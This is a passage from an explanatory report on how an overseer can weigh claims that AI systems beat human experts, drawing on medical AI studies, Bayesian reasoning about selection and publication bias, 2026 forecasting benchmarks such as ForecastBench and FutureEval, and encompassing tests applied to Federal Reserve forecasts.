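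Earlier AI claims are the closest comparison for a new one, and many of them come from medicine. Nagendran, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, reviewed 81 non-randomised studies that compared AI with doctors at reading medical images, and judged 58 of them to be at high risk of bias. One system for diagnosing cataracts in children was 98% accurate in a non-randomised trial but 87% accurate in a randomised one, where senior consultants were 99% accurate. In another randomised trial, though, an AI that alerted doctors to polyps during colonoscopies raised the share of patients in whom they found a precancerous growth from 20% to 29%.

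Breast cancer screening produced a sharper reversal. Freeman, Geppert and colleagues (2021), in *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes*, found that all five AI systems tested in five small laboratory studies beat a single radiologist. In three larger studies, covering 79,910 women, 34 of 36 systems did worse than a single radiologist, and all 36 did worse than two or more radiologists deciding by consensus. The larger studies were biased in the radiologists' favour, because women whom radiologists had originally recalled got further tests, which made their cancers more likely to be recorded. Even so, an overseer who took these 36 systems as the reference class would start with a probability of 6% or less that a new system beats a single radiologist.

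Performance figures for AI systems go out of date quickly. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025) covered 83 studies of generative AI. According to the summary in *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries*, the AI models were about as accurate as non-expert physicians and 15.8 percentage points less accurate than experts. A year and a half later, *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) reported scores on primary-care cases. For choosing diagnostic tests, Anthropic's Opus model scored 90.3 out of 100 and physicians scored 66.9. For choosing the first treatment, the scores were 86.6 and 61.2. The two studies used different cases and different measures, and the 100-point scale was exploratory. Still, an overseer who started from the 2025 average would be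 judging current models by the results of much weaker ones.

When an AI forecaster is announced to have beaten an intelligence agency on general political questions, a 10% to 40% probability that it is actually better seems defensible. The estimate should be lower than the record of statistical rules suggests because the agency has secret evidence, but recent progress in AI is a reason to go higher than the mammography record. The probability also depends on what "better" means, since an edge of any size is more likely than a large one.

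### What one significant win is worth

Bayes' rule combines the starting probability with the test result. In terms of odds:

odds after a win = odds before × (chance of a win if the AI is better ÷ chance of a win if it isn't)

A starting probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. If the test has an 80% chance of detecting a real edge (its power) and a 5% chance of finding one that doesn't exist, a win multiplies the odds by 16, to 16 to 9, which is a probability of 64%. Colquhoun gets the same answer by counting. Out of 1,000 claims, the 100 true ones produce 80 wins and the 900 false ones produce 45. Of the 125 wins, 45 are false, which is 36%.

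Now suppose a developer makes twenty independent attempts and reports the best one. An AI with no edge has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance of at least one significant win. If the chance of detecting a real edge stays at 80%, the reported win multiplies the odds of a real edge by only about 1.25, which raises its probability from 10% to 12%. If the edge is real in all twenty attempts, at least one of them is almost certain to succeed, and a formula in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) gives a probability of about 15%.

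| Probability before the test | After a win in one attempt | After the best of 5 | After the best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 51% | 18% | 7% |
| 10% | 64% | 28% | 12% |
| 40% | 91% | 70% | 45% |
| 50% | 94% | 78% | 55% |

The probability that the system outperforms the experts therefore depends heavily on the choice of reference class. After the same single win, an overseer who starts from the mammography record puts it at about 50%, while one who starts from the record of statistical rules puts it at 91%.

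The penalty for repeated attempts applies when they all test the same claim and the failures stay hidden. If the developer had published all twenty results, one win and nineteen failures would be strong evidence that the AI had no meaningful advantage over the experts. The penalty also doesn't apply when twenty companies each test their own product once and all publish. If each product has its own 10% chance of being better than the experts, any significant win among them is still about 64% likely to be real.

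A win is less believable when the test is small. The comparison between the amateurs' market and the analysts' market had only a one in four chance of detecting a real edge. A significant win in such a test would raise the probability that the edge is real from 10% to only 36%. It would also exaggerate the lead, because only lucky results reach significance. In Colquhoun's simulations, when a test detected 78% of real effects, the average significant result overstated the true effect by 14%. When the chance of detection is one in four, the average significant lead is about twice the true one.

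Some scientists think a starting probability of 10% is far too low. In *A counterview of ‘An investigation of the false discovery rate’*, Loiselle and Ramchandra (2015) asked eleven senior physiologists how often experiments had supported their hypotheses, and the average answer was about 70%. They point out that at a starting probability of 55%, only about 5% of significant results would be false. They admit that the survey is somewhat circular, because the physiologists had used the usual significance tests to decide which hypotheses were right. Jager and Leek instead analysed 5,322 *p*-values (measures of how surprising a result would be if there were no effect) from medical journals. *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals* reports their estimate that 14% of the significant results were false, and mentions several limitations of their study.

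Replication studies give a more direct figure. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences* reports that 151 of 274 positive claims from published papers, or 55%, held up when tested again. Researchers had already announced these results, so the 55% already reflects luck and selection. An overseer who starts at 55% and then treats the announcement as further evidence is counting it twice. The single-attempt formula gives 55% if only about 7% of the claims that researchers tested were true, but the rate could also be 55% if more of them were true and researchers had made several attempts at each.

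### How selection produces winners

An announced win usually belongs to the best of many entrants, so some of its lead may be luck. Suppose 20 AI systems are exactly as good as the experts and their luck is independent. On average, the luckiest will lead the experts by about 1.9 standard errors, which is nearly enough for a significant result. The luckiest of 500 will lead by about 3, and the ForecastBench benchmark has had 527 entries. On 71 questions with *s* at 0.15, those leads would be 0.033 and 0.054. Actual entrants often share an underlying model and answer the same questions, so their luck overlaps and the winner's lead from luck will usually be smaller.

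The experts in a comparison are also selected. The studies that Nagendran and colleagues reviewed had a median of four experts. With so few doctors, one or two weak ones can be enough for the AI to win.

Developers and researchers can also choose questions that suit the AI. Of the 1,086 women in the five small mammography studies, 520 had cancer, whereas screening programmes find cancer in fewer than one woman in a hundred. A system that flags too many healthy women looks much better in a sample where almost half the women have cancer. Forecasting tests can similarly leave out questions with little news coverage or let each side skip the questions it finds hard.

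Researchers choose which method and which score to report after the results come in, as Goldstein and colleagues did with their twenty or so methods. Ioannidis counts such choices as bias, which he defines as the share of failed analyses that researchers still present as findings. If a win has a 10% chance of being real before the test, and the test has 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, even a bias of 10% lowers the chance that a reported win is real from 64% to 39%.

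Finally, losses tend to go unannounced. Nagendran and colleagues reviewed 81 studies, of which 77 had abstracts comparing the AI with clinicians. Only two of those abstracts described the AI as not superior. That is hard to reconcile with the larger mammography studies, in which most systems lost. Newer research has the same problem. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that in reviews from 2026, doctors who use language models do better on average than those who don't on several measures of diagnosis, but that the risk of publication bias remains substantial.

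### Fortunes made by AI traders

Stories about trading profits combine several of these effects. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts a meeting at a prediction market conference with a start-up founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Another founder said his company was beating the stock market by 25%. The blogger believed them both but allowed that the stock market result could be luck.

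Luck alone is a poor explanation for the Kalshi profits. If prices are fair, a trader with no edge has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of ever turning $35 into $2 million, whatever the strategy. This limit, which is the same kind that applied to the imaginary dollar in the betting test, assumes that the founder risked only the $35 and had not lost other stakes first. For one such fortune to be likely by chance, tens of thousands of people would have to gamble similar sums and be willing to lose everything. That many customers of a large exchange might conceivably do so, but not that many AI start-ups.

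The stock market claim is harder to assess. If such a fund's annual returns typically vary by about 10 percentage points, a lead of 25 points is 2.5 standard errors, about what the luckiest of 100 funds with no edge would achieve in a year. The company also said it beat two prediction markets by similar margins, which would make luck a less likely explanation.

Even a real trading edge doesn't show that an AI forecasts better than experts, because profits come from other traders' mistakes and an AI can search hundreds of markets for them every week. The Kalshi founder did not expect to repeat his success, because his AI had already taken the easy profits and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest.

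Preseen, the company that made the Kalshi profits, also entered a bot in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a public contest with about fifty questions and a field that included strong human forecasters. The bot came third, but was down to about 40th partway through the summer contest. Only two of the ten best humans from the spring were in the summer top ten. With so few questions, luck strongly influences who finishes near the top, so neither result is much evidence of how good the bot is.

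### Tests that are harder to win by luck

The best protection is for the developer to publish the exact system, the questions, the scoring rule, the experts it will face and the end date before the test begins. A developer that replaces its model every few months could register a rule instead of a specific system, such as always entering its newest public model. The record would then cover the developer's models in general, which may be what an overseer needs to know about.

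After an announcement, the overseer can ask for a rerun on fresh questions. Suppose that, given a win that was the best of twenty attempts, the probability that the system outperforms the experts is 12%. If the same system then wins a single new test with 80% power, the probability rises to 69%. If it fails, the probability drops to about 3%. Using questions whose answers nobody knows yet also prevents leakage, in which information about the outcome reaches a system during a backtest.

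If a rerun isn't possible, the overseer can apply a stricter standard of significance. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of attempts, so the best of twenty needs a *p*-value of at most 0.25%. With *s* at 0.15, detecting a gap of 0.05 would then take about 135 questions instead of 71. Colquhoun considers this correction too harsh and prefers a method by Benjamini and Hochberg, which limits the share of declared wins that are false. It ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.25%, the second with 0.5%, the third with 0.75% and so on. The last *p*-value at or below its threshold counts as a win, as do all those ranked before it. If the four smallest of twenty *p*-values are 0.1%, 0.4%, 0.6% and 0.9%, and the rest are above 5%, the Bonferroni correction accepts only the smallest, while the Benjamini–Hochberg method accepts all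 four.

These corrections all need an honest count of the attempts. Without one, an overseer can follow Colquhoun's general advice and ignore any result with a *p*-value above 0.1%. A win that passes this threshold would raise a 10% starting probability to 99% if it came from a single attempt and to 82% if it was the best of twenty, assuming the test still had 80% power.

An overseer can also discount the size of a lead. If the true leads of all the entrants vary around zero with a standard deviation *τ*, and the measured lead has a standard error *e*, the best estimate is

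estimated true lead = measured lead × *τ*² / (*τ*² + *e*²)

With *τ* at 0.02 and *e* at 0.018, a measured lead of 0.05 shrinks to about 0.028. If *τ* is right, the formula applies to the winner of a large contest as well as to a single entrant. Estimating *τ* requires the scores of all entrants, including those that lost.

### The cost of too much doubt

Doubting an AI system can also mean forgoing its benefits, as breast cancer screening shows. In 2021 Freeman and colleagues concluded that AI was not ready to replace the two radiologists who normally check each scan, and called for studies in real clinics. A randomised trial of 105,934 women has since compared AI-supported screening with the usual double reading. According to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), cancers appeared between screenings in 1.55 women per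 1,000 with AI support and 1.76 without it, which met the trial's standard for being no worse. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI-supported programme detected 29% more cancers and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

Some of the extra cancers may have been harmless, a danger Freeman and colleagues had warned about. But a health service that treated the 34 earlier failures as conclusive would have kept paying for nearly twice as much reading and would probably have missed some dangerous tumours. The doubts of 2021 were reasonable, and they did little harm because researchers still ran the trial.

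How sure an overseer needs to be depends on how harmful each mistake would be. If rejecting a better source is three times as harmful as adopting one that is no better, adopting the AI makes sense once the probability of a real advantage passes 25%. From a starting probability of 10%, one clean win is enough to pass that threshold, but a win picked as the best of twenty is not. A 12% chance may still justify a rerun, which might take a few months of forecasting.

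## Have AI systems overtaken the best human forecasters?

By December 2026 the best AI forecasters had roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on short-range questions about public events, but no test has clearly shown them to be ahead. As recently as spring 2025, a team of professionals was still easily beating a team of AI systems. Most of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and FutureEval, run by the forecasting website Metaculus. Both projects pose questions before anyone knows the answers.

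### How ForecastBench works

Each round of ForecastBench has 250 dataset questions and 250 market questions. A program generates the dataset questions from templates, using public records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. The market questions come from four forecasting sites, including Metaculus and Polymarket, and many concern one-off events. One was whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that a model can't have learned the answers in training, because nobody knows them when the forecasts come in.

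The human side is much smaller. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, and the leaderboard still uses their median forecasts. AI systems have been answering new sets ever since, so ForecastBench has to allow for some questions being harder than others. On market questions, it measures difficulty by the market's own error:

adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due

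In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (a forum name; 2026) worked through the benchmark's public code and data. By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved. The superforecasters scored 0.083 on them and the market scored 0.100. This gives the superforecasters an adjusted score of −0.017, where a negative score means they beat the market.

Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench estimates how hard each one was from the scores of those who answered it. It then converts the average scores for dataset and market questions to the Brier Index and weights them equally, so the superforecasters' 57 market questions count as much as their 521 resolved dataset questions.

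### The July 2026 result

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had likely matched superforecasters. The best system, built by the company Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news on each, discards what is old or irrelevant, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then analyses the reasoning behind these forecasts and produces the final probability.

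The institute could not distinguish Cassi's overall accuracy from the superforecasters'. The *p*-value was 0.41, meaning luck alone would produce a gap like this about 41% of the time. The *p*-values were 0.15 and 0.16 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. The institute said the results fitted equal accuracy better than an AI lead, and warned that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time.

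On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters, which no AI had done before. The institute considers this significant because AI has a natural advantage on dataset questions, where it can look up long series and work out base rates quickly. AI systems had already matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard for those questions alone.

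The institute expects most such early rankings to last, but some have not. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, noted in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026. Three of the models had fallen below them by mid-April.

By the autumn, superforecasters and the best AI systems had almost identical overall scores. Harford gives 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models with no special tuning. The gap between the top two corresponds to about 0.0006 in Brier score. If *s* (the standard deviation of the gap from question to question) is 0.15, detecting a gap that small would take more than 400,000 questions.

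The institute promised a new round of superforecaster forecasts for autumn 2026. It was still collecting them when Harford wrote and does not appear to have published any results by early December.

### Professionals against bots

FutureEval gives people and AI systems the same questions in the same season. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports on the spring 2026 contest. From January to April, 173 AI systems, which Metaculus calls bots, answered 297 questions on topics from Tesla's car deliveries to global temperatures in March. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on Metaculus, answered 99 of the same questions. They had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots forecast during the last hour and a half and could not see the professionals' answers.

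Metaculus chose ten bots for the AI team by their results on the other 198 questions. This was a sensible precaution, because a bot that got into the team through luck had no reason to stay lucky in the contest itself. Metaculus then combined each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median, and compared them:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

Both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. An average of −20 means the bots typically gave that outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and an average of −1 means about 1% less.

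| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals' lead was too large to be luck (Metaculus gives a *p*-value of 0.00001). By the following spring, the lead had nearly disappeared. The two periods used different questions, but the improvement is about four standard errors, so luck is unlikely to explain it either.

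*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives a *p*-value of 0.935 for the professionals' remaining lead, which doesn't prove a tie. The last interval in the table, calculated from that *p*-value, is wider than the one for spring. Either the professionals or the bots could still have a real lead of about 6%.

It is also too early to say whether AI forecasters will level off at their current level. The researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because most of the remaining error is unavoidable. The blog's author has found no decisive refutation and expects a clear answer within two years. Bots had been improving by about 0.9 points a month, or 3.6 points over a four-month season. The team gained only 1 point between spring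 and summer, but the standard error of that change is about 3.7 points, so the trend may have continued or stopped.

These results apply to a few carefully built systems. A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08. In the spring, the best bot using Metaculus's standard prompt came 18th of 173, whereas a bot using that prompt had come second of 96 a year earlier. The software around a model now matters more than it did, so an overseer should ask for the record of the exact system being offered. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems.

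### The Metaculus Cup

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, the public contest in which Preseen's bot came third in spring 2026. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, the best human had 621, and bots held five of the top ten places. These standings come from *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), whose author works with Preseen.

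A year earlier, de Neufville had written that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. De Neufville now thinks the models are close, mainly because they can do a week's worth of human research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's election board. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters to learn of the Pope's travel plans.

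Even so, de Neufville compares the Cup to an exhibition match, and luck has a large effect on results over about fifty questions. Top human forecasters already use AI for research, so their scores don't show what people can do unaided. Metaculus (2026) lists the autumn Cup as running until 1 January 2027, so it has no winner yet.

### Why the tests can give different rankings

In FutureEval's spring contest the two teams finished almost level, but when Metaculus ranked forecasters individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot. Much of this difference is probably due to teamwork. The professionals could read one another's forecasts and comments, so each person's score already reflected help from nine colleagues. The bots worked separately, so combining them added more. The top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2 or better.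 By summer the individual ranking was also closer, with four professionals ahead of every bot.

The choice of score also matters. On a simple count of wins, the professionals were clearly ahead, with the better forecast on 64% of the spring questions. If both teams had been equally likely to win each question, a split that uneven would have happened only about one time in a hundred.

A count of wins is a poor measure of accuracy, though. Suppose a certain kind of event happens 93% of the time. On 93% of the questions, a forecaster who always says 95% will be closer to the outcome than one who always says 93%, but will be less accurate overall. In the spring contest, the averages were so close because many of the bots' wins were larger than the professionals'.

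FutureEval also penalizes confident mistakes much more than ForecastBench does. If the bots say 99%, the professionals say 90% and the event doesn't happen, the bots lose 230 points. Over 99 questions, that mistake would lower their average by 2.3 points, more than the gap in spring. The same mistake would raise their average Brier score by less than 0.002.

Some rankings reward answering more questions, including Metaculus's, which uses total score. Preseen-Chestnut, a second bot from Preseen, answered 71 of the 99 shared questions and ranked 15th, even though its average score was higher than those of six of the ten professionals.

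Finally, the mix of questions can favour one side. In spring, the bot team did better than the professionals on questions that asked for a number (3.47), but worse on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice ones (−5.02). There were few questions of each type, so the pattern may not last. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's best guess was that bots were very slightly better in finance and people very slightly better at everything else.

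### Are the human scores too old?

The main objection to ForecastBench is that its human forecasts date from July 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI developers can keep improving their systems against a human score that never changes. It also says that the superforecasters worked largely alone, in a hurry and with little chance to update their forecasts. On average, about eight of them answered each question, whereas Good Judgment normally assigns at least 16, who discuss and revise their forecasts.

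The change in the published scores between April and August 2026 shows how confusing the comparison can be. In April, the superforecasters had a Brier Index of 80.3 on market questions and the nearest AI had 75.8. By August, the superforecasters had 75.6 and Cassi's system had 76.6. The superforecasters' forecasts hadn't changed, and neither had their adjusted score of −0.017. Their index fell because ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of all its resolved market questions before converting:

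index = (1 − √(adjusted score + average market Brier score)) × 100

The average market Brier score rose from 0.056 to 0.077 as harder questions resolved, which lowered everyone's index and made the superforecasters appear to decline when they had not. With this effect removed, the best AI still improved, from about 0.002 worse than the market to 0.022 better.

Dominus checked whether the superforecasters had been given a favourable mix of questions. Forecasters generally find it easier to beat the market when its price is near 50%, so a set with many uncertain questions could overstate their skill. Correcting for this changed their score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

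The adjustment also assumes that market prices are as accurate now as they were in 2024. If traders using AI have since made prices more accurate, beating the market by a given amount is harder today, and ForecastBench understates how good the AI systems are. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it is plausible given how much money has moved into these markets.

Comparing a single AI model with a crowd's median forecast could be unfair to the model. As a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out, the median usually beats any one member of the crowd. This objection applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

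FutureEval best addresses the complaint about old forecasts because its professionals work on current questions and can discuss them. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's finding that professionals had led in every contest "by a large margin". That was true of the results published by then, but the spring and summer 2026 results don't support it.

Good Judgment can still argue that a full team of superforecasters, revising its forecasts over several months, would do better than Metaculus's professionals did in three days. The company says no language model has matched its superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admits the sample is small. It has called for a public contest with regular updates and questions chosen by decision-makers.

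### Does the AI just copy the market?

For each market question, ForecastBench gives entrants the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. A system could do fairly well by repeating that price. According to Good Judgment, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the prices.

ForecastBench tested how much the price helps by running basic models on the same questions with and without it. Their typical index was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always saying 50%. With the price it was 68.1, still below the 70.9 they would have earned by repeating the price unchanged. These basic models lack the research tools that leading entrants use, so Cassi's system might not do as badly without prices.

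Dominus compared 527 entries with the market and found that 442 were significantly worse. After a correction for running so many tests, none was significantly better. The adjusted scores use the market price on the day forecasts were due, although Dominus describes the comparison as being with the price that entrants "were handed". The newer price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084 for the older one, so some of the 442 might have matched or beaten the price they were given. In a separate count, 204 of 273 leaderboard entries scored no better than the older price would have, but these differences were not tested for significance.

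Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. Without the correction, their *p*-values were 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus considers these fair to report because other people had named both before the analysis began. That reason is convincing for the superforecasters, whom ForecastBench included as its human standard from the start, but less so for Cassi's system, which the institute named in July because it was already doing well on the leaderboard. The August test reused many of the same results, so it could not separate the system's skill from any luck that had helped it stand out.

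A forecast can be close to the market price without being copied from it. On half the market questions, the price was within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so any sensible forecaster would often give a similar number. The superforecasters had the prices too, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

How much a system improves on the market price matters more to an overseer than whether the system looked at that price. A system that follows the price adds little when a market already covers the question. Questions put to an intelligence agency will often have no market, and a system's score on ForecastBench's market questions may be a poor guide to how well it forecasts without one.

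### The interest-rate test

The Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and Good Judgment's superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onward. The AI did about as well as the market. According to Good Judgment's summary, the AI had by its own account "relied heavily on market-based trackers" for its April 2026 forecast. The newspaper concluded that the system could not yet identify where the market was wrong.

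Good Judgment says that its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and the AI's fell below 90% before rising again. The cut happened, but on the Brier score, saying 100% instead of 92% gains only 0.006 when the event occurs and loses 0.15 when it doesn't. The Federal Reserve makes about eight of these decisions a year, so the test covered around 14. With so few decisions, most of them easy to predict by the final week, the test can't establish which forecaster is best.

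Good Judgment also cites the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. Market prices shifted to imply that the Federal Reserve would stop raising rates, while the superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and turned out to be right. The company argues that an AI anchored to market prices would have changed its forecast with the market. This is a reasonable concern about that kind of system, but one episode chosen by a company that sells human forecasts is weak evidence that its forecasters have a general advantage.

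### Backtests and leakage

The Financial Times used a backtest, as have many researchers who claim that AI beats people. A backtest on old questions gives results in hours instead of months, but it risks leakage. The model may have learned the outcome in training, or its search tool may find a page written or edited after the event. Developers can't solve this by telling the model to ignore what it knows. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* measured a 52% gap in Brier score between models told to pretend they didn't know the answers and models that didn't know them.

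In September 2024, Long Phan and colleagues announced that their AI system had beaten the crowd of human forecasters on 177 old Metaculus questions. The system scored 0.0934 and the crowd scored 0.0952. With *s* at 0.15, that lead is about a sixth of a standard error. The system's original forecasts scored 0.0999, and it overtook the crowd only after Platt scaling, a statistical adjustment that corrects probabilities that are too close to 50% or too extreme. Phan and colleagues did not apply this adjustment to the crowd's forecasts.

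Another researcher, Danny Halawi, tried the system on different questions and could not reproduce the result. Leakage may have contributed to the original score, because the model's knowledge may have extended past its supposed cutoff date and Google's search engine had wrong dates for some articles.

A stronger study tested the AIA Forecaster, a system from the investment firm Bridgewater. On two ForecastBench rounds whose questions had already resolved, it scored 0.108, compared with 0.111 for the superforecaster median. Its developers checked for leakage and found it in 1.65% of search results.

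A little leakage could explain a lead of 0.003. If the system had learned the answers to 3% of the questions and scored zero on them, its average on the others would be 0.111, the same as the superforecasters'. The share of questions affected could be higher than 1.65%, because the system reads many search results for each question. The study is therefore better evidence that the system roughly matches the superforecasters than that it beats them.

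The developers also ran a live test on 64 prediction-market questions in August 2025, when the outcomes were not yet available to the model or its search tool. The system scored about 0.100. They said that 64 questions were too few to distinguish its performance from the market's.

### The missing contest with intelligence analysts

The people who competed in ForecastBench and FutureEval worked from public information, so neither benchmark directly compares AI with an intelligence agency. An overseer also can't safely infer that AI would beat an agency from the premises that AI now matches superforecasters and that superforecasters would probably have beaten the ICPM. The superforecasters in ForecastBench worked under different conditions from the elite teams of the ACE tournament, the ICPM's prices were never the agencies' official judgement, and the ICPM closed in 2020, before any of these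 AI systems existed.

Some public projects compare AI with specialists. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that monitors American democracy, compares AI forecasts by Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch with those of experts and Metaculus users in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). Only six of the events have expert forecasts, and these experts do not have an agency's secret sources.

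None of the tests above compared an AI with analysts who could use their classified files. An agency could be running such a test on a classified network, where outsiders can't see the results.

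## How can an outsider tell whether the experts know something the AI does not?

An outsider can take past cases to which the AI gave the same probability and check whether the experts rated the events that happened as more likely than those that did not. If so, the experts know something that the AI's forecasts leave out, even if the AI has the better average score. This check requires a record of the experts' forecasts and the outcomes, but not the experts' evidence. It is much harder when a decision hides or changes the outcome, as when a judge jails a defendant or a government acts on a warning.

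### Less accurate but still informative

Suppose an AI forecaster gives each of 100 possible attacks a 20% chance, and 20 of them happen. An agency gives 25 of the attacks a 60% chance, and 14 of those happen. It gives the other 75 a 40% chance, and 6 of those happen. On the 0-to-1 scale, where lower is better, the AI's Brier score is 0.160 and the agency's is 0.194, so an overseer who had to follow one source would pick the AI.

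That choice would waste what the agency knows. Attacks in the agency's first group happened 56% of the time and those in its second group 8% of the time, but the AI could not distinguish the two groups. The agency's percentages were badly calibrated, but an overseer who replaced them with 56% and 8% would have scored 0.117 on these questions, better than either the agency or the AI.

Alur, Laine and colleagues make the same argument with a simple model in *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023). An outcome depends on one factor that everybody can see, another that only the expert can see, and some noise. The algorithm makes perfect use of the public factor. The expert sees both factors but notes only whether each is positive or negative. Under some plausible assumptions the algorithm is more accurate, yet only the expert's judgement reflects the private factor. Another expert might ignore the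 private factor and also be less accurate than the algorithm. An outsider who knows only that the algorithm was more accurate can't tell which kind of expert it was compared with.

The study that compared the Good Judgment Project's amateurs with the analysts' market, the ICPM, measured only accuracy, so the analysts could have lost by 35% and still known things that would have improved the amateurs' forecasts.

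### The encompassing test

The standard way to look for such knowledge is an encompassing test, which works like this:

1. Collect questions that both sources answered at the same time. Write each outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.
2. Use regression to find the numbers *a*, *b* and *c* that best fit the past outcomes in the equation below.
3. Work out the margins of error for *b* and *c*, allowing for questions that are related to one another.

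outcome = *a* + *b* × (AI's forecast) + *c* × (agency's forecast) + error

| Weight on the AI (*b*) | Weight on the agency (*c*) | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | About 0 | The agency adds nothing to the AI's forecast |
| About 0 | About 1 | The AI adds nothing to the agency's forecast |
| Clearly positive | Clearly positive | Each source improves on the other |
| Uncertain | Uncertain | The record is too short, the forecasts are too alike, or neither is any good |
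| 1 or more | Clearly negative | The agency makes the AI's mistakes in exaggerated form, or its warnings prevent attacks |

When the agency's forecast adds nothing to the AI's, statisticians say that the AI's forecast encompasses the agency's. But a positive weight on the agency's forecast doesn't prove that the agency has secret evidence. If both forecasts are based on the same newspapers and each has its own random errors, both get positive weights because averaging them cancels some of the errors.

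A shorter version of the test makes the two weights add up to 1:

outcome − AI's forecast = *a* + *c* × (agency's forecast − AI's forecast) + error

If *a* is zero and *c* is 0.3, outcomes lie on average 30% of the way from the AI's forecast to the agency's. In the example of the 100 attacks, *c* is 2.4, about 4.6 standard errors above zero. It is greater than 1 because the agency's forecasts for its two groups differed by only 20 percentage points, while the actual outcomes differed by 48. The constant *a* is −0.60, which corrects for forecasts that were too high overall.

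The number of questions this takes depends on how much the sources disagree. Let *σ* be the typical size of the forecast errors and *g* the standard deviation of the gap between the two forecasts. For an 80% chance of detecting a true weight *c*, the overseer needs roughly

*n* ≈ (2.8 × *σ* / (*c* × *g*))²

With *σ* at 0.4 and *c* at 0.5, that is about 500 unrelated questions if *g* is 10 percentage points and about 125 if it is 20. An agency weight that is not significantly different from zero is therefore weak evidence that the agency knows nothing the AI does not, unless the record is long or the two sources often disagree.

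Current AI forecasters can be the less accurate side in such a test. Bridgewater reported in 2025 that its AIA Forecaster was less accurate than market prices on a set of prediction-market questions, but that combining its forecasts with the prices was more accurate than using the prices alone.

### The Federal Reserve's secret forecasts

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is the best-studied institution with hidden forecasts. Its staff predict inflation and economic output before each meeting of the committee that sets interest rates. The Fed keeps these forecasts secret for about five years, after which anyone can score them.

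Romer and Romer (2000), in *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, found that the Fed knew a good deal about future inflation that commercial forecasters did not. An earlier version, *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (1996), sets out the test in detail. It used staff forecasts from November 1965 to December 1991 and three commercial sources: the forecasting firm Data Resources and the median forecasts from two surveys of professionals. For each commercial source and each number of quarters ahead, the regression was

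actual inflation − commercial forecast = *a* + *c* × (Fed forecast − commercial forecast) + error

For quarters after the current one, *c* was typically between 1 and 1.5 and almost always significant at the 1% level. A *c* of 1 means that when commercial forecasters expected 4% inflation and the Fed's staff expected 5%, inflation averaged about 5%. Someone with both forecasts should have put almost no weight on the commercial one.

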